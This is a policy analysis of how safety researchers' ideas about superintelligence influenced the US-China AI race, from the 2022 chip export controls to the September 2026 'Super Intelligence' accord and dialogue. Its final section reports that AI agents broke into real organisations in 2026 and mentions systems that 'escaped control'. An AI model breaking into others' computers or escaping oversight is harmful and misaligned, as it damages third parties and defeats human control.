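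In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Schmidt explained his concern by pointing to China's stated goals of dominance in AI and in two fields that have nothing to do with an intelligence explosion, quantum computing and robotics.

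### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration announced new export controls on 7 October 2022, after a partial disclosure in September had caused weeks of confusion (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). The rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. They applied to all of China, whereas earlier rules had targeted particular companies or military buyers. The researcher Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes the controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips.

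There was an ordinary security argument for restricting chip sales to China. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which blurs the line between its companies and its armed forces. The United States had previously banned only sales to military users, and resellers inside China had got the chips to the military anyway. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* concludes that a ban on the whole country was overdue. Governments have also restricted a rival's technology before without any theory of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom did not keep key technologies out of Soviet hands, and in 1987 American analysts discovered unexpectedly advanced propellers on Soviet submarines.

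CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called in a September 2022 speech for "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. His list included microelectronics and quantum computing as well as AI, which suggests that he didn't expect AI alone to be decisive, even though the quoted phrase might sound that way.

The evidence for the influence of safety ideas is mostly about officials' backgrounds. WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several officials whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission before leading White House policy on technology and national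 security. The others included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers.

The White House advisers seem to have made the controls broader. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, the WIRED article, quotes former officials who credit Chhabra's skill and determination with making the chip strategy happen. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department remembers the White House pushing to restrict more items than his department wanted. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later called holding China back "a fool's errand". Her department would still have issued some controls, so the advisers' documented influence is on how far the controls went.

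It is unclear whether these advisers acted because they expected an intelligence explosion. A second WIRED article, *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*, reports that the motive was the risk that China would reach certain AI "thresholds" first. The word suggests a race with a finish line, but the article appeared in 2025, when AGI was a common topic in Washington, and that may have influenced people's memories. The thresholds could also be military, such as AI good enough to plan an operation. An internal memo from 2022 that gave self-improving AI as the reason would settle the question, but the public evidence consists of recollections, career histories and Sullivan's speech.

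Critics also point to grants from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. It funded CSET, the RAND Corporation and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that former CSET staff in the White House and Commerce Department heavily influenced Sullivan. Naked Capitalism goes further in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on a Politico investigation. A foundation worried about global catastrophes did help pay for the institutions where the policy took shape. But the grants don't show what the same analysts would have recommended with other funding, and many people who want to slow China's military down have never worried about superintelligence.

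Triolo argues that AI alignment researchers first took up computing power as a way to control advanced AI in general, including its misuse by terrorists, and that people in Washington turned it into a way to control China around 2021 and 2022. Bostrom had written about decisive strategic advantage in connection with open and closed research, not great-power competition. If Triolo is right, the researchers pointed out that chips are a convenient place to apply pressure, and security officials chose to apply it to China.

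The timing of the October 2022 controls is the best argument that the researchers mattered. Officials acted nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, and before most people had any reason to think that large models were important. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. For officials to choose that target, someone had to believe early on that scale mattered.

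Without the safety community's ideas, Washington would probably have restricted chipmaking machines at about the same time, since Schmidt's commission had recommended it for its own reasons. A country-wide ban on AI chips might not have come until after ChatGPT. Assuming a 30 per cent chance that a similar ban would have come in 2022 anyway, a 40 per cent chance that it would have come a year later, and a 30 per cent chance that it would have come two and a half years later, the expected delay is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.5, or a little over a year. A defender of the researchers could reasonably halve that by giving more weight to the military argument. Either way, the safety community's ideas affected the controls less than they affected the founding of OpenAI, because more people in government already wanted to do something similar.

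### After ChatGPT

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, the ideas spread among American policymakers that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate for good. These are the same steps as in the charge set out at the beginning of this report. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China, and that the staff had designed every move to keep China from reaching AGI first.

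In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that those in the middle tier could import. That tier included some American allies, who complained loudly, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The caps were meant partly to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted hardware through third countries. But governments seldom ration exports of a general-purpose technology to their allies, and they are more likely to do so if they think a few large data centres could be decisive. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender, and that the controls should not be up for negotiation.

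The same fears also made the Biden administration more careful at home. Its 2023 executive order required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that rhetoric about existential risk was drawing regulators towards hypothetical future systems and away from present harms such as surveillance. The influence it describes is separate from any pressure to develop AI faster.

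The two best-known essays of 2024 argued for faster AI development. Aschenbrenner's, in June, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would realize the importance of AGI and that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought a comfortable American lead would improve safety, because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work when the intelligence explosion came. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires China to do nothing while America builds a decisive weapon, and the American government to want to use its lead for safety. They doubt the second condition holds under Trump.

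Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep pace. The entente would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they liberalised, and confront them with a superior AI-equipped military if they didn't. Amodei credited the strategy to a RAND draft, so it had passed from a think tank with safety funding to the head of a laboratory. Triolo recalls Amodei warning in 2017 that an AI race with China could create "the perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. Amodei expected powerful AI on both occasions but drew nearly opposite conclusions about China.

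Neither essay can have caused the 2022 controls, but both came early enough to encourage a recommendation made in November 2024. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. This is the clearest official statement in the record because it names AGI as the goal and racing as the way to reach it. Aschenbrenner's influence passes the hoop test, since his essay had been widely discussed for five months, but that hardly shows he persuaded the commissioners. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that an AGI race was "a suicide race".

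Nobody set up the programme. Companies continued to provide the money for general AI, and neither Biden nor Trump took over a laboratory. A year later Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission applies AI to scientific research rather than trying to build AGI. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), its stated purpose was to win a race for global technological dominance.

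### "When the Chips are Down"

*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed attempt to identify who promoted the idea of an AI race with China in Washington. Much of Liu's article in Transformer comes from it. The paper applies process tracing to lobbying. It follows the race narrative through testimony, advertisements, company submissions, donations and officials' careers, and compares it with the policies that followed.

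They found that technology companies had used the same story to argue for nearly everything they wanted, including military contracts and lighter regulation. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran television advertisements with a similar message.

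The paper's other main finding is that different groups supplied the story to the Biden and Trump administrations. The groups around Biden were CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, and Schmidt and his later think tank, and they mostly favoured denying China chips. Those around Trump were Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI, Palantir, Nvidia and associates of Peter Thiel. They mostly favoured deregulation, and some wanted to sell chips to China. Rendall and colleagues also cite the paper on the story's harms, which include more secrecy and less cooperation on safety research.

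A company can ask for a policy and later get it even if the government would have adopted it anyway. Companies lobbied on both sides of the chip question, so one side was bound to look influential whatever the government did. Officials also had sources outside the industry, including China's published plans and their own intelligence agencies. The paper is good evidence that the industry spread the race story and profited from it, but weaker evidence that officials would have thought differently without the industry.

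Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI risk, and Hashim edits Transformer. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses this in the article. These ties could bias the account in either direction. Writers from the safety field have some interest in blaming industry for the race, and this paper mainly does. But the writers also name their own funder among the organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy, an admission that deserves some weight.

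Hashim had already written in Responsible Statecraft that lobbyists bring up China "because it works". Andreessen likewise says that policymakers who start a conversation in favour of regulating AI change their minds when he mentions China and decide that American companies have to win.

### A new administration and the same race

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would hamper its own. His colleague Krishnan was dismissing the idea of imminent AGI. Six months later, the administration's action plan opened with the statement that the country was in a race for global dominance.

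| | Under Biden, 2022–January 2025 | Under Trump, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What winning meant | Staying far ahead and keeping China from advanced AI | A world that runs on American technology |
| Chips for China | A ban on the best AI chips, tighter in 2023 and again in 2024 | A ban on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, reversed that summer; case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 from January 2026 |
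| Chips for everyone else | Three tiers, with caps for the middle one | Withdrawal of the tiers, and a drive to export the whole "American AI stack" |
| Rules for developers at home | Safety reports to the government | Removal of the reporting rules and other barriers |

The race has continued under Trump officials who don't believe AGI is imminent, so belief in an intelligence explosion is not necessary to keep a state race going. The belief may still have been needed to start the race, since these officials inherited a contest that others had described to them for years. But officials who had barely considered AGI were already competing with China over AI in 2019, which is about as close to a clean comparison as this subject allows.

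The race did change form, most visibly in chip policy. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the United States gains 3 a year from chip controls for five years, while they hold China back. After that it loses 4 a year, because Chinese chipmakers that grew under the controls take customers from American ones. The United States is ahead by 15 after five years, breaks even after eight years and nine months, and is behind by 25 after fifteen years. An official who expects the contest to last five years should keep the controls, and one who expects it to last fifteen should drop them, even if they agree on the yearly gains and losses.

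An official who thinks the contest will last either five years or fifteen should keep the controls only if the chance of five is above 62.5 per cent. If holding China back until an early finish would secure a prize worth another 60, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. So belief in a finish line affects chip policy as it affected companies in the earlier examples, even when confidence is fairly low. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* makes a similar distinction, without the arithmetic, between people who want military victory and guard the best systems closely, and people who want economic victory and treat AI more like oil.

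But the change of administration altered more than beliefs about AGI. The Wire China describes how export controls became bargaining chips in Trump's trade negotiations. Nvidia, which calls the controls "misguided", had more support in the White House than before. Phenomenal World (2025) offers a commercial explanation: American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad. Any of these could have loosened the chip rules even if Krishnan had firmly believed in AGI.

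The administration was not consistent either. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of unsold stock. The administration had dropped the ban by August. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal for sales of H200-class chips to China with conditional review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Sellers have to identify the end users and prevent resale, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) expects those conditions to be very hard to enforce inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence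 to rule the world would hardly help its rival build it.

In 2026 the same government also put controls on AI models themselves. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't quickly identify which users were foreign, especially those working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* discusses this as a cyber security issue. Officials who had allowed chip exports had become nervous about what particular models could do, without first having to change their minds about AGI.

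Safety researchers therefore seem to have had a modest influence on whether and when the American government began racing, and a considerable influence on how it raced between 2022 and early 2025. Some of that approach has lasted, because Trump loosened Biden's chip controls but did not abolish them. The researchers' effect on the race's intensity is harder to judge. Deregulation probably encouraged companies to go faster, and *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the idea of a race against China at the centre of that deregulation. But the deregulators were mostly people who thought the safety researchers were wrong.

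### What Beijing wants

China's government is the other side in any state race, and its plans look different. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015 and aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and help the country cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but this commits it to very little. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require.

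This fits the view that a general-purpose technology is enough to make a government compete. But China differs from the United States in more than how much its government has heard about intelligence explosions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them. American export controls are one reason for the chip shortage, so the race itself could have caused part of the contrast between the two countries.

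Published plans are also an incomplete guide to what a government wants. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't behaving "in public" as though it were racing to superintelligence, and they cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about the subject. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes the contest between the two powers as "genuinely first-past-the-post", with the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers deciding which of them dominates. If Beijing saw the contest that way, it would probably stop Chinese companies from giving their models away. So far it has promoted the spread of Chinese AI abroad, even though a company can't take back a model it has published.

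Several writers fear that Beijing will start racing because Washington keeps saying it already is. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, experts including Verity Harding, DeepMind's first head of policy, warn that the arms-race story could become self-fulfilling. Triolo describes one way this might happen, in which Chinese leaders act against Taiwan because they believe American companies are about to reach AGI with chips made there.

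So far, Beijing has reacted more to American policy than to American writing, though the fear that such writing could provoke it is reasonable. After Washington imposed export controls on chips, Beijing put more effort into making its own, and by May 2025 it had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a snowball effect, in which each side's measures provoke harsher ones. Brookings, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, has argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. American officials and companies have spoken of a race since 2017, but Beijing has still not launched a crash programme for AGI.

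Rhetoric can do harm inside China even if it doesn't lead to such a programme. When the American action plan came out in the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told a meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but the defenders' reply doesn't address this kind of harm.

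### "Super intelligence" in the autumn of 2026

In June 2026, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, between companies and between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On 13 September, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump about the appeal, and he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and his vice president, JD Vance, said that companies asking for regulation were offering a Trojan horse.

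The tone had changed eleven days later, when the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Washington said both sides had agreed to the name. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, but said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

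On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

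A year earlier, Trump's advisers had treated talk of imminent AGI as an embarrassment. His use of the word "superintelligence" is less of a victory for the researchers than it looks, because he was more likely to have picked it up from the company heads who signed the accord than from anyone at Oxford. The researchers supplied the word, but by 2026 many others were using it, and Meta had named a laboratory after it.

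The accord's contents are a better guide than its title to whether the idea of an intelligence explosion shaped it. It calls for auditors, internal controls and board committees, which governments also ask of banks after a scandal. A government preparing for an intelligence explosion would want to know how much of the research that improves AI was the work of AI itself, and might limit it, as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would. The accord's three promises would make equal sense for a company whose software kept breaking into other people's computers, which was roughly the situation. Similarly, the channel for incidents serves an interest two nuclear powers have in telling each other when an AI system has escaped control, whether or not it will ever improve itself.

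Events also explain the timing better than the idea of an intelligence explosion, which was available to this administration for twenty months while it removed safety rules and sold chips. Then AI agents broke into real organisations, the leading executives publicly asked for restraint, and the White House acted within weeks. Without the researchers, those break-ins would probably still have led to audits and some kind of contact with Beijing, under a less dramatic name. The researchers may have made the executives take the break-ins more seriously. In a September essay, which Ferguson (2026) quotes with some scorn in *AIpocalypse Now*, Amodei wanted companies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Two years after he proposed the entente, the same belief about what AI would become had led him to ask for talks with China.

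Cowen's prediction that doomsday talk would give security officials more control over AI has held up fairly well. Security officials beat the Commerce Department over chip controls in 2022. On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Cowen's conclusion that doomsters speed up AI has held up less well, because the security officials' main achievement was to slow China down, and the loosening of rules at home came mostly from people who ignored the doomsters.

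Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, cites a Chatham House paper arguing that only a major crisis would bring governments together on AI, and doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would be enough. He also notes that Xi wants AI to remain "always under human control" and that Beijing has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, aimed at poorer countries, so Washington and Beijing are also competing over who writes the rules. The summer's break-ins were far less serious than such a disaster and still led to a dialogue, which is more than Garton Ash's argument would suggest, though neither government has agreed to limit anything. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the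 rivalry with Beijing. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.
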